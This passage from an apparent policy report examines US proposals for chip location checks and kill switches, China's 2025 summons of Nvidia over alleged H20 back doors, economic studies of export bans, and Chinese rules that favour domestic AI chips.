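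It also did not name the experts. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster, follows the CAC's claim with a remark by Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist who sponsored the House bill. Foster had said the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. In the newspaper Global Times, 马 and 武 (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Beware! There are many ways to put a back door in a chip"), reported that Foster also wanted to stop chips without an export licence from starting up. The 2025 bill would have required location verification and only a study of stronger measures, but Chinese readers could find support for a kill switch in one sponsor's remarks.

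Neither the CAC's statement nor these two reports cite any US research on on-chip controls. The closest match to that research is in a CGTN commentary, *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), which says that American AI chips may already have features for "license locking, usage monitoring, and other usage restrictions". The list resembles what CNAS and other US researchers had proposed building, but Durdu attributes it to "U.S. intelligence insights" and treats the proposed features as ones that chips may already have.

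A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The largest company fine that Geopolitechs identifies for these offences is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. Failing one would have barred operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, from buying the H20, and private companies might have avoided it too. At the time of the summons, the CAC had not publicly announced a review.

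Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would exploit them. It compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. It defended software for diagnostics and performance monitoring, as long as customers know about it and consent.

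Nvidia's denial and the experts' claim could both be true. The CAC's statement said that the technology was mature, not that Nvidia had installed it. A software update can add a timing check to an H100, so a chip with no location check today could have one next month. The denial was also hard to verify. Liu Xinran, a cybersecurity researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications quoted by 马 and 武, pointed out that nobody could quickly rule out a back door because most of the H20's design is secret and its key drivers and firmware are closed to outsiders. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, nevertheless demanded "convincing security proofs".

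### What happened to H20 orders

Nvidia had expected strong demand. Reuters reported on 29 July that the company had ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, a week earlier. Asia Times put the order's value at about $3.6 billion. The order reflects what Nvidia hoped to sell rather than what Chinese customers had agreed to buy.

By then Chinese agencies were already discouraging purchases. The fullest account is a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the matter. As Notebookcheck summarises it, the CAC issued "window guidance", an informal instruction without a published rule, within a week of Lutnick's interview. Citing security grounds, it told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology repeated the message in conversations with technology companies. The National Development and Reform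 Commission, the state's economic planning agency, then asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips of any kind. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* adds that the CAC's halt was to last until the government finished a national security review, and that companies risked substantial fines for ignoring it.

On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending firms notices discouraging use of the H20. They objected most strongly to its use in government or national security work, by either state enterprises or private companies.

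The public campaign ran alongside these private instructions. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, told readers they could choose not to buy a chip that was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe. The account also claimed that Nvidia chips could allow "remote shutdown" through a hardware back door, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Reuters does not give the account's source for that claim.

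Some companies postponed purchases and reduced their orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, which also draws on the Financial Times. In mid-August Tencent said that it had enough chips and no plans to buy H20s. These reports show that demand weakened, but they do not quantify the lost sales. Deliveries in those weeks would be a poor measure of demand because Nvidia still needed export licences. To get them, it agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the China sales, a deal that became public only on 10 August. In September the CAC went further and told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

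Tencent planned to replace H20s with a combination of Chinese chips and more efficient software, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

Chinese experts nevertheless expected domestic chipmakers to benefit. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a reprinted China Daily report, Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecommunications industry association, said that security concerns would accelerate the adoption of Chinese chips. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, said that Huawei's Ascend chips might match the H20 technically but could not run as wide a range of AI models, because developers had spent two decades building on Nvidia's CUDA software. If fear of back doors moved enough users to Chinese chips, developers might write software that let programs run on both Nvidia and Chinese chips. That would remove an important barrier to adoption, though it would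 not directly help with memory or manufacturing equipment.

Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set a much higher standard, according to ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips*. He argued that foreign concessions would be short-lived unless China controlled the entire chip supply chain, from design software to photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. An export ban supports that argument just as well as a tracking rule does.

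### How much tracking explains

If the Financial Times has the sequence right, neither the White House's tracking proposal in the AI Action Plan nor Beijing's summons of Nvidia could have caused Chinese companies to stop buying H20s. By about 22 July, shortly before the plan came out and nine days before the summons, the CAC had told companies to halt orders. The Chip Security Act could have caused the halt, since it was already public. It had been public for more than two months without any reported Chinese order to stop buying H20s, but for most of that time the US ban was in force and there were few purchases to stop.

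The newspaper's sources blamed Lutnick, whose interview senior Chinese officials found "insulting". They said the three agencies coordinated their response to it. Tom's Hardware points out that talk of addiction also recalls the Opium Wars, when Britain forced China to legalise the drug. The interview may also have influenced the decision by giving officials more reason to worry about the bill. Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on its technology, and tracking and remote disablement are ways of exploiting that dependence. We cannot tell from anonymous sources how much the insult and the worry about dependence each mattered to the people who made the decision.

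The revenue deal came too late to explain the summons or the first halt, but it may have deepened the mistrust afterwards. The Star's *Voice of doubt in Nvidia's H20 chips grows louder in China* suggests this, since Yuyuan Tantian attacked the chip on the day the deal became public.

Trade bargaining explains the summons better than it explains the private guidance. The CAC summoned Nvidia publicly, two days after the Stockholm talks. OODA Loop's *China Draws Red Lines on US Chip Tracking With Nvidia Meeting*, a digest of a Bloomberg analysis, notes that Chinese state-backed organisations had openly used H20s for some time. Analysts thought Beijing was telling Chinese firms to be careful, warning other countries to be wary, and pressing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to persuade the White House to drop its tracking plans. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, saw the summons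 as a warning about Nvidia's future products, not as a sign that officials had found a flaw in the H20. Nvidia was then developing a more powerful chip for China based on its Blackwell design.

On this reading, the tracking proposals provoked the summons because Beijing wanted to stop them. Risky Bulletin's *China with the accusations again* similarly suggests that the CAC most likely wanted to know whether the bill would cover the H20 and how likely future chips were to have back doors. Both would be anticipation effects. However, a government may protest against a tracking law because it still wants to buy the chips. The CAC was also making other accusations at the time, alleging the day after the summons that US intelligence agencies had hacked a major Chinese military enterprise in 2022.

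China's existing industrial policy is the most serious rival explanation. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the US export controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" a drive for self-reliance already under way. China had opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in late 2024, and regulators were pressing data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from domestic makers. The H20's return threatened that policy. A Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that companies kept buying the H20 only for its faster memory and CUDA.

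American officials had openly described the H20 sales as a way of holding Huawei back. China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), a comment piece from 4 August, mentions the tracking proposals near the start but discusses this motive at much greater length. It quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying the policy would "deprive Huawei of having this giant market share in China". If the Chinese government wanted Huawei to have that market share, it had a reason to discourage H20 purchases even if it did not fear tracking. Industrial policy also explains why the planning agency objected to every Nvidia chip, and why Yuyuan Tantian complained about the H20's performance and energy use.

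The aim of winning customers for Huawei does not fully explain the restrictions, because officials were strictest about government and national security work, where a leak or a sudden shutdown would do the most harm. Security officials probably wanted foreign chips out of sensitive systems, while economic planners wanted orders for domestic ones. The tracking proposals gave the security officials a better argument, which may have made it easier to stop companies like ByteDance from buying a chip they wanted. That would be a modest effect on purchases, and the evidence does not show that the orders would have gone ahead if nobody in Washington had mentioned tracking.

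### Micron and Intel

Chinese authorities had already acted against American chipmakers on security grounds when no on-chip control was at issue. On 31 March 2023 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the memory maker Micron, with the stated purpose of keeping vulnerable products out of critical infrastructure. On 21 May it announced that Micron had failed. Geopolitechs recounts that some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and that many firms the ruling did not cover became very cautious about dealing with the company. The damage was serious enough that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, raised the matter with the Chinese government.

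In 2024 the officially backed Cyber Security Association of China called for a review of Intel's products, complaining of repeated security vulnerabilities and high failure rates. The government had taken no substantial action by the summer of 2025.

Micron suffered a harsher formal penalty than Nvidia had by the end of August 2025, even though no one in Congress was proposing to put location checks or kill switches into Micron's memory. A security complaint from Beijing is therefore weak evidence that on-chip controls caused whatever follows. Such a complaint may also lead to no action, as in the Intel case.

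The regulator's reference to American legislation set the Nvidia case apart. Geopolitechs considered the planned location checks the CAC's key reason for getting involved and the most unusual feature of the case. The CAC had to make its own allegation about Micron's products, but in Nvidia's case it could quote US politicians. Even a bill that never passes may make such accusations easier to bring and more convincing to Chinese companies.

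### Location checks and kill switches in Chinese statements

The CAC used separate terms for tracking and remote shutdown, and it attributed only the tracking proposal to US lawmakers. But it then classed both as back doors and asked Nvidia to answer for them together. Other official media focused on remote shutdown, the more frightening of the two. A People's Daily commentary on 1 August described a scenario in which electric cars suddenly lose power on the motorway, according to Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*, though a location check could not cause such a failure.

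The most careful technical discussion, by 马 and 武, treats tracking a chip and disabling it separately but shows how one could lead to the other. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, told them that code hidden in a chip's driver could work out the chip's location from nearby WiFi networks and record how long it had been running. The maker could slip such code into a routine update, because customers can rarely inspect every update in full. (WiFi would be of little use in most data centres, whose servers use cables, but the point about updates still holds.) Researchers at Qi'anxin, another Chinese security company, described two ways to disable a chip. A circuit in its power supply could cut the electricity on a remote command, or the start-up program could check the chip's location or authorisation and then stop it from running or slow it down.

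The start-up method matters most for the Chip Security Act, because a location check becomes a kill switch once a rule is added that disables the chip depending on the result. Both companies sell protection against this kind of threat, and they described what an attacker could build without claiming to have found it in an H20. But a buyer who finds their reasoning plausible will not be much reassured by a promise that a chip only reports its location.

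In mid-August Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers. The trackers travel with the cargo and have no connection to the chips' computing. The state news agency Xinhua nevertheless said on 15 August that they showed the "instincts of a surveillance empire", and warned that customers would look elsewhere if they saw American chips as Trojan horses. Zhang and Woo (2025), in *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*, point out that Washington had long made similar accusations about Chinese telecommunications equipment and vehicles.

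On the same day, Durdu took nearly the opposite position in the CGTN commentary, citing the shipment trackers as proof that the United States could enforce its export rules without putting surveillance into the chip. This was a personal opinion, but it suggests that Chinese commentators can distinguish shipment trackers from on-chip surveillance when they want to. The official Chinese response has not become milder, although the American proposals have. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy condemned the plan to pass the revised Chip Security Act, as Chow reported, even though that text did not require any change to the chip.

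## What studies of export bans show

No US law has yet required on-chip controls, so economists cannot measure their effect on Chinese chipmaking. Studies of export bans offer indirect evidence, because bans also give Chinese buyers a reason to distrust American supply. The main studies use data that end in 2024 at the latest, before Senator Cotton introduced the first Chip Security Act in May 2025, so very little of the effect they measure can be a reaction to tracking. This makes them a fairly clean baseline for judging what on-chip controls might add.

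### China's plans before the bans

China set out to make its own chips well before the United States tried to cut off its supply. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* traces the policy to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and launched large state projects to reach it. In 2014 the Chinese government issued a guideline for the chip industry and, that September, set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, reports that the fund's first phase had about $20 billion and its second, begun in 2019, had $28 billion. Made in China 2025, a broader industrial plan, aimed for Chinese-made chips to fill 70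 per cent of the domestic market by 2025.

None of this required China to stop buying abroad, since a factory equipped with Dutch and American machines could count towards the 70 per cent. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes Hu Qili, the minister in charge of the information industry in 2000, as saying that South Korea's chipmakers had prospered by cooperating with the United States and Japan, and that China could not succeed by working "behind closed doors". China therefore had a well-funded programme before the bans, but it relied on foreign technology.

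### The main US measures

| Date | Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut-off of ZTE from US suppliers; listing of the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in October | Supplies to single companies |
| May 2019 | Listing of Huawei | Huawei's access to US chips, software and technology |
| 2020 | Wider licensing for military users in June; listing of SMIC | Chips, and SMIC's tools for making advanced ones |
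| August 2022 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's best AI chips | Chips |
| October 2022 | Rules on advanced computing and chipmaking | Chips, tools, and work by Americans in Chinese chip factories |
| October 2023 | Tighter version of the 2022 rules, in force from November | Chips and tools |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, which Washington reversed in July | Chips |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Computing power rented abroad |

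"Listing" means that the Commerce Department puts a company on its Entity List. Anyone sending the company controlled American goods then needs a licence, which officials normally refuse. Before 2018 the department never listed more than 25 Chinese organisations in a year. Since then it has averaged 140 a year, with 308 in 2024 (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*).

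The H20 ban and the November 2026 rule are too recent for any of the studies to cover. When the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as extending to chips that never enter China.

### Who replaced the American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the most direct evidence on suppliers. It matches the Commerce Department's lists to a database of which companies supply which, then compares each newly listed Chinese firm with unlisted Chinese firms that also bought from the United States, over the three years before and after the listing. If listed firms added five Chinese suppliers and the comparison firms added three, for instance, the method attributes two to the listing. This difference-in-differences design works only if both groups would have changed at the same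 rate without the listing.

Listed firms formed an estimated 50 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than they otherwise would have. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third, the American share fell by at least a quarter, and the total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This is good evidence that bans make Chinese companies buy more from each other.

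The study is weaker evidence about chips. The listed companies work mostly in telecommunications, transport and electronics, and they contribute only 211 yearly observations to the supplier data. The database also gives every relationship equal weight, so a new supplier of cables counts as much as a new supplier of lithography machines.

Some of the lost American business went to other foreign suppliers. Revenues rose by 14 to 17 per cent at suppliers in allied economies such as the EU, Japan and South Korea after the United States listed one of their Chinese customers. A Chinese firm that replaces an American machine with a Japanese one is less exposed to Washington, but it is no closer to self-sufficiency. A simulation in *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) suggests that such switching could be very large. If the United States and China stopped trading chips altogether, American firms would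 lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese firms would pick up only $9 billion of that, less than South Korean, European, Taiwanese or Japanese firms would. The simulation assumes that those other countries keep selling.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that American suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that the US government had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of those relationships and formed about 40 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients imply 38 to 41.) One likely reason is that a supplier risks a penalty if its customer passes the goods on to a listed company. Location verification might ease this problem by letting the supplier check where its chips had gone.

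Share prices of affected American suppliers fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the level predicted from the wider market, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. This loss matters for competition, but it does not measure what China gained.

### Bans on chips and bans on tools

A ban on AI accelerators leaves Chinese customers looking for substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking tools makes those substitutes harder to produce. The United States imposed both in October 2022, so studies of Chinese companies since then mostly measure their combined effect.

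Bonnet and colleagues come closest to separating them. They used monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 in 32 product categories along the chip supply chain to compare categories that US rules covered with those they didn't, and shipments to China with shipments elsewhere.

American chip exports to China fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison flows, though this estimate barely meets a loose standard of statistical significance. American tool exports did not change significantly. Tool exports to China from the other economies in the study rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent. Taiwan, whose chip industry works closely with American firms, was the exception and sold China less of both chips and tools.

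The rules of June 2020 and August 2022, which mainly covered chips, had no clear effect on what other countries sold to China. The October 2022 rules, which also covered chipmaking tools, were followed by a 28 per cent rise in other countries' exports of these tools to China, and the tighter rules a year later by a 74 per cent rise. The increase became clear only after about eight months. By then the Netherlands and Japan were preparing their own controls, and the study suggests that Chinese firms were buying tools before those controls took effect.

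If so, this is a large anticipation effect. The machines added to China's production capacity, but no one in China learned how to build such machines as a result.

*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study by the South Korean government institute KIEP, appears to contradict this. It reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5 per cent after October 2022. The fall was most noticeable in regions with advanced factories and foreign owners such as Samsung and SK Hynix, while Dutch exports rose. Other countries' sales built up over months, so the choice of period could explain much of the difference between the studies. Foreign-owned factories may also have cut their orders while Chinese-owned ones stocked up.

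The trade categories are too broad to pick out AI accelerators, and this affects how large the chip ban looks. Bonnet and colleagues convert the 21 per cent fall into the export tax that would have had the same result. They assume that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 5 per cent:

equivalent tax = 21.6 per cent ÷ 5 = 4.3 per cent

The 4 per cent figure is an average that includes many ordinary chips China could still buy. A tax of that size would be too small to justify building a chip industry, but companies there could not legally buy an H100 at any price.

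China's share of world chip production did not fall much or for long after the bans. Bonnet and colleagues present this only as a description, without a comparison group, and they think the new factories that opened in 2023 came from investments planned long before.

### Research and patents

The best-designed study of innovation, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older and milder measure. In 2006 the Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses. It dropped 18 categories after a review, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in June 2007. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

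Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90 per cent, and imports from the whole world by 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms then raised research spending by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent. Most of the response came from private firms. Their patents covered many subjects besides the restricted goods, which suggests that some firms were redesigning their products to do without those goods.

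Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in those technologies by 361 per cent. They had filed almost none before, so the increase amounts to 0.07 extra applications per firm per year, or one for every 14 firms. The study had to infer who supplied whom from tax records that begin in 2014, so some of those firms may have become suppliers after 2007 because they had innovated.

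The increase in patents remains when the researchers match each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, but the increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant. The data end in 2013, so they can't show whether the inventions led to competitive products. Most of the restricted goods were machinery and electrical equipment, and the findings may not apply to a ban on advanced lithography machines.

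Studies of the Entity List disagree even about whether listing a firm increases or reduces innovation. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they call very preliminary, found that listed firms, their Chinese suppliers and other importers of the same goods all did more research and filed more patents. Investors seem to have expected the suppliers to benefit, since the suppliers' share prices rose when the US government listed their customers. Albertson and colleagues cite several other recent papers that find more innovation after a listing.

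*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no significant increase in research spending among listed firms between 2015 and 2022, even though the firms under the strictest licensing received more financial support from the Chinese government. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) found that sanctions on a technology reduced the patent output of Chinese firms that worked with American partners. The reduction was smaller for firms that already held many patents or worked in fields where China was close to the American frontier.

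The effect of a ban may depend on which technology it cuts off, which would help reconcile these findings. Han, Jiang and Mei, in work summarised by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, used patent citations to identify which technologies build on which. Sanctions on upstream technologies, which others build on, reduced Chinese firms' innovation, productivity and profits, while sanctions on downstream technologies raised them. Chipmaking tools are upstream of accelerators in the supply chain, and probably in the patent citations too. A firm cut off from a finished product can try to make its own version, but it may be unable to if the tools are also banned.

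Bans can also reduce the flow of ideas into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with other fields.

### What happened to the listed companies

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, studied how being placed on the Entity List affected Chinese firms, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. They started with 1,227 Chinese entries on the list and found enough data for 149 firms. On average, listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent, relative to similar unlisted firms. The revenue loss was 35 per cent in the first year and 82 per cent by the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020. Listing had no significant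 effect on solvency.

The solvency result is less reassuring than it looks, because the sample includes only firms that published at least three years of accounts after their listing, which would exclude any that went bankrupt in the second year.

The 58 per cent figure also does not measure how much Chinese industry lost as a whole. Suppose a listed firm and an unlisted Chinese rival each sell 100, and customers move orders worth 30 from the listed firm to the rival. The listed firm now sells 70 and the rival 130, a gap of 60, although together they still sell 200. Such shifts would not explain the whole result, since the study includes many rivals and the listed firms had lost American inputs. But a ban could badly damage the companies it names while reducing the country's output by much less.

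### The dispute over whether bans backfired

The argument that export bans backfired is that they forced Chinese chipmakers to buy from domestic suppliers. Castro (2026) writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the restrictions caused China some friction but accelerated its push for self-sufficiency. The most convincing account of how this could happen comes from a former employee of Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, quoted in The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push is turning US export controls into a domestic boom*. According to the former employee, factories such as SMIC's used to prefer American tools and hardly gave Chinese ones a chance, but after the 2023 restrictions they "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers".

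A toolmaker learns what is wrong with its machines by running them in a working factory, but a factory manager who can buy a reliable American machine has little reason to risk production on an untested Chinese one. The ban removed the American option, which gave Naura an opportunity that money alone could not have given it. Naura's revenue grew by 30 per cent in the first half of 2025, and The Decoder reports that it filed 779 patents, more than double its 2020 figure. By then Beijing was also telling chipmakers to buy domestic equipment, so these gains were not due to the ban alone.

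According to a Morgan Stanley count cited in TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, about one in five Chinese stock market flotations in 2026 involved a company working on a technology that China depends on foreigners for, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. The increase is consistent with the captive-demand argument, but it could also have happened because the government steered investment towards those companies for reasons other than the export controls.

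Defenders of the bans reply that Beijing had already decided to pursue self-sufficiency. CSIS notes that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. But that was three years after the ZTE ban, two after Huawei's listing and one after SMIC's. The Big Fund's larger second phase also came after American bans had begun. Only the commitments from before 2018 clearly show what China intended without those bans. At that time, the government was willing to spend heavily while Chinese factories kept buying foreign tools.

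Defenders of export bans have better evidence that tool bans slowed production. In February 2023 SMIC warned that mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant might start one or two quarters late because it could not get key equipment. CSIS also reports that the memory maker YMTC was laying off a tenth of its workforce after the restrictions. China still cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) forecasts that this bottleneck will last. The Decoder reports that scientists in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, but former ASML engineers assembled it using parts from the secondary market. The project shows that the effort had become urgent but still depended on foreign technology.

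CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argues that the danger comes from incomplete bans. If foreign competitors can fill the gap, China reaches the frontier faster, develops substitutes and then competes with American firms around the world. Trade data show that European and Japanese toolmakers did fill the gap. But a complete ban would also give Naura every customer in China. It would reduce how many chips China could make in the next few years, but increase the reward for replacing the missing machines.

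Both sides can therefore be right. Suppose a chipmaker spends $100 million on tools, including $20 million on Chinese ones. A ban blocks $50 million of its foreign purchases, and it spends $10 million of that on Chinese tools instead. Its total spending falls to $60 million and it can make fewer chips, but the Chinese share of its spending rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Someone concerned with how much computing power China has this year would say the ban is working, while someone concerned with when China will no longer need foreign tools would worry.

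Bans on chipmaking tools affect the timing of China's self-sufficiency more than bans on chips do, because equipment is probably the part of the supply chain that takes China longest to develop domestically. The tool bans have given Chinese toolmakers customers they could not win before, but the toolmakers have also lost foreign parts and expertise. Whether self-sufficiency comes sooner depends on whether the gain outweighs the loss, which none of the studies measures. There is strong evidence that bans redirected Chinese purchases and mixed evidence that they increased innovation, but nobody has shown that they changed when China will become self-sufficient.

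### How much pressure the bans already apply

China's chip industry has faced eight years of escalating export bans, and more than a thousand Chinese organisations are on the Entity List. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that even buyers of ordinary chips have started to switch to local suppliers, partly to hedge against future export controls and partly because of government pressure and better Chinese products. Chinese planners therefore have reason to consider American supply unreliable even without on-chip controls.

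Remote disablement would also threaten chips that Chinese companies have already paid for, and studies of export bans can't show how those companies would react to that.

By CAIS Action Fund's estimate for 2024, if location checks stopped half of chip smuggling, Chinese buyers would lose chips worth $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. China spent more than three times as much, about $11.45 billion a year, on extra chipmaking tools from other countries after the US bans.

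## Chinese rules that favour domestic chips

An on-chip control can change what a company buys only if the company has a choice. In China many buyers have little choice left, because the government has told them to use domestic chips. This section lists the main rules and instructions, along with one that covers chipmaking equipment.

| Measure | Date | Who must comply | Public text? | Enforcement |
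|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 79, on replacing foreign software | September 2022 | State-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors | No | Quarterly progress reports, with a 2027 deadline |
| Instruction against Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D | September 2025 | Large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance | No | Direct orders from the internet regulator, the CAC |
| Domestic AI chips in state-funded data centres | Reported November 2025 | New data centres that took any state money | No | Orders to remove foreign chips or cancel purchases |
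| Industry ministry's procurement list | Reported December 2025 | Government and other public-sector buyers | Known from press reports | Buyers choose from approved suppliers |
| Half of new chipmaking equipment to be domestic | Reported December 2025 | Chipmakers adding capacity | No | The state refuses permission to build |
| "Secure and reliable" list of AI chips | 26 May 2026 | Government bodies, state firms and security-sensitive projects | Yes | Makers of uncertified chips may lose contracts |

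The certification list of May 2026 is an official announcement, which DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) cites by title and number. Outsiders know of the other measures mainly through reporters' anonymous sources, and Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, uses the word "reportedly" for each one it records. The reports can also change. In September 2025 the Financial Times wrote that the CAC had told companies to stop buying all Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Officials can also relax a secret rule without announcing it.

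### What the rules require

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees state companies, issued Document 79. *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024) reports that officials and executives could read the order but not copy it. CSET has translated a public notice with the same number, SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022). It urges state firms to innovate but doesn't mention foreign software, so the instruction on foreign software that Lin describes is presumably in a version SASAC never released.

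The order covers software rather than AI accelerators, but state buyers were already replacing foreign hardware. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo, an eastern port city, wanted servers from brands such as Dell with Intel processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. Some state companies have delayed replacing essential systems because they doubt that the Chinese products are stable enough. Buyers that comply give suppliers user feedback as well as revenue. The China head of The Asia Group told Lin that software needs this feedback continuously.

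AI accelerators entered government purchasing later, in December 2025, when the industry ministry added processors from Huawei and Cambricon to its approved list, according to a Financial Times report that Agarwal cites in *China turns to domestic AI chips*. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* reports that the ministry acted before Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 on 8 December.

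The "secure and reliable" list followed in May. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, reports that two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for secrecy, certified nine chips from seven Chinese makers for three years. Cambricon was missing, although the industry ministry had approved its processors five months earlier. It may not have applied, since World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* reports that applications are voluntary. The certification scheme dates from December 2023 and originally covered products such as computers and operating systems.

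The data-centre rule reaches further into the private sector. According to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, new projects with any state funding may use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete must remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials decide case by case on projects that are further along. A private company in the north-west that had received state money and planned to use Nvidia chips had to suspend its project before construction began. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the rule could cover much of the market. Reuters' sources did not identify the agency behind the rule or know whether it applied nationwide.

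The equipment rule affects what Chinese factories can make rather than what AI companies can buy. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), another Reuters report, says that chipmakers must show through their procurement tenders that at least half the equipment for a new or expanded plant is Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. They hope plants will eventually use only Chinese equipment, but they are more lenient towards advanced production lines, for which Chinese toolmakers cannot yet supply everything.

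This rule affects the date of China's independence more directly than the other five, since equipment is probably the slowest layer to replace. One source told Reuters that the rule had sped up the toolmaker Naura's work on etching machines, which SMIC was testing on an advanced line. Lithography was much further behind. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, while an advanced lithography machine costs tens of millions of dollars. On-chip controls do not directly affect any of this.

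### The H200 as a test case

The H200 is much more capable than the H20, which Beijing discouraged in 2025, and Chinese companies wanted it for training models. Donald Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the US government set the terms in January 2026. Officials would review each application and impose security conditions, and eligible chips would pass through the United States, where they would incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

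Beijing's position in January was unclear. Global Trade Alert records a reported restriction on H200 purchases on 14 January, but according to other reports, Beijing was letting three large technology companies buy them. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

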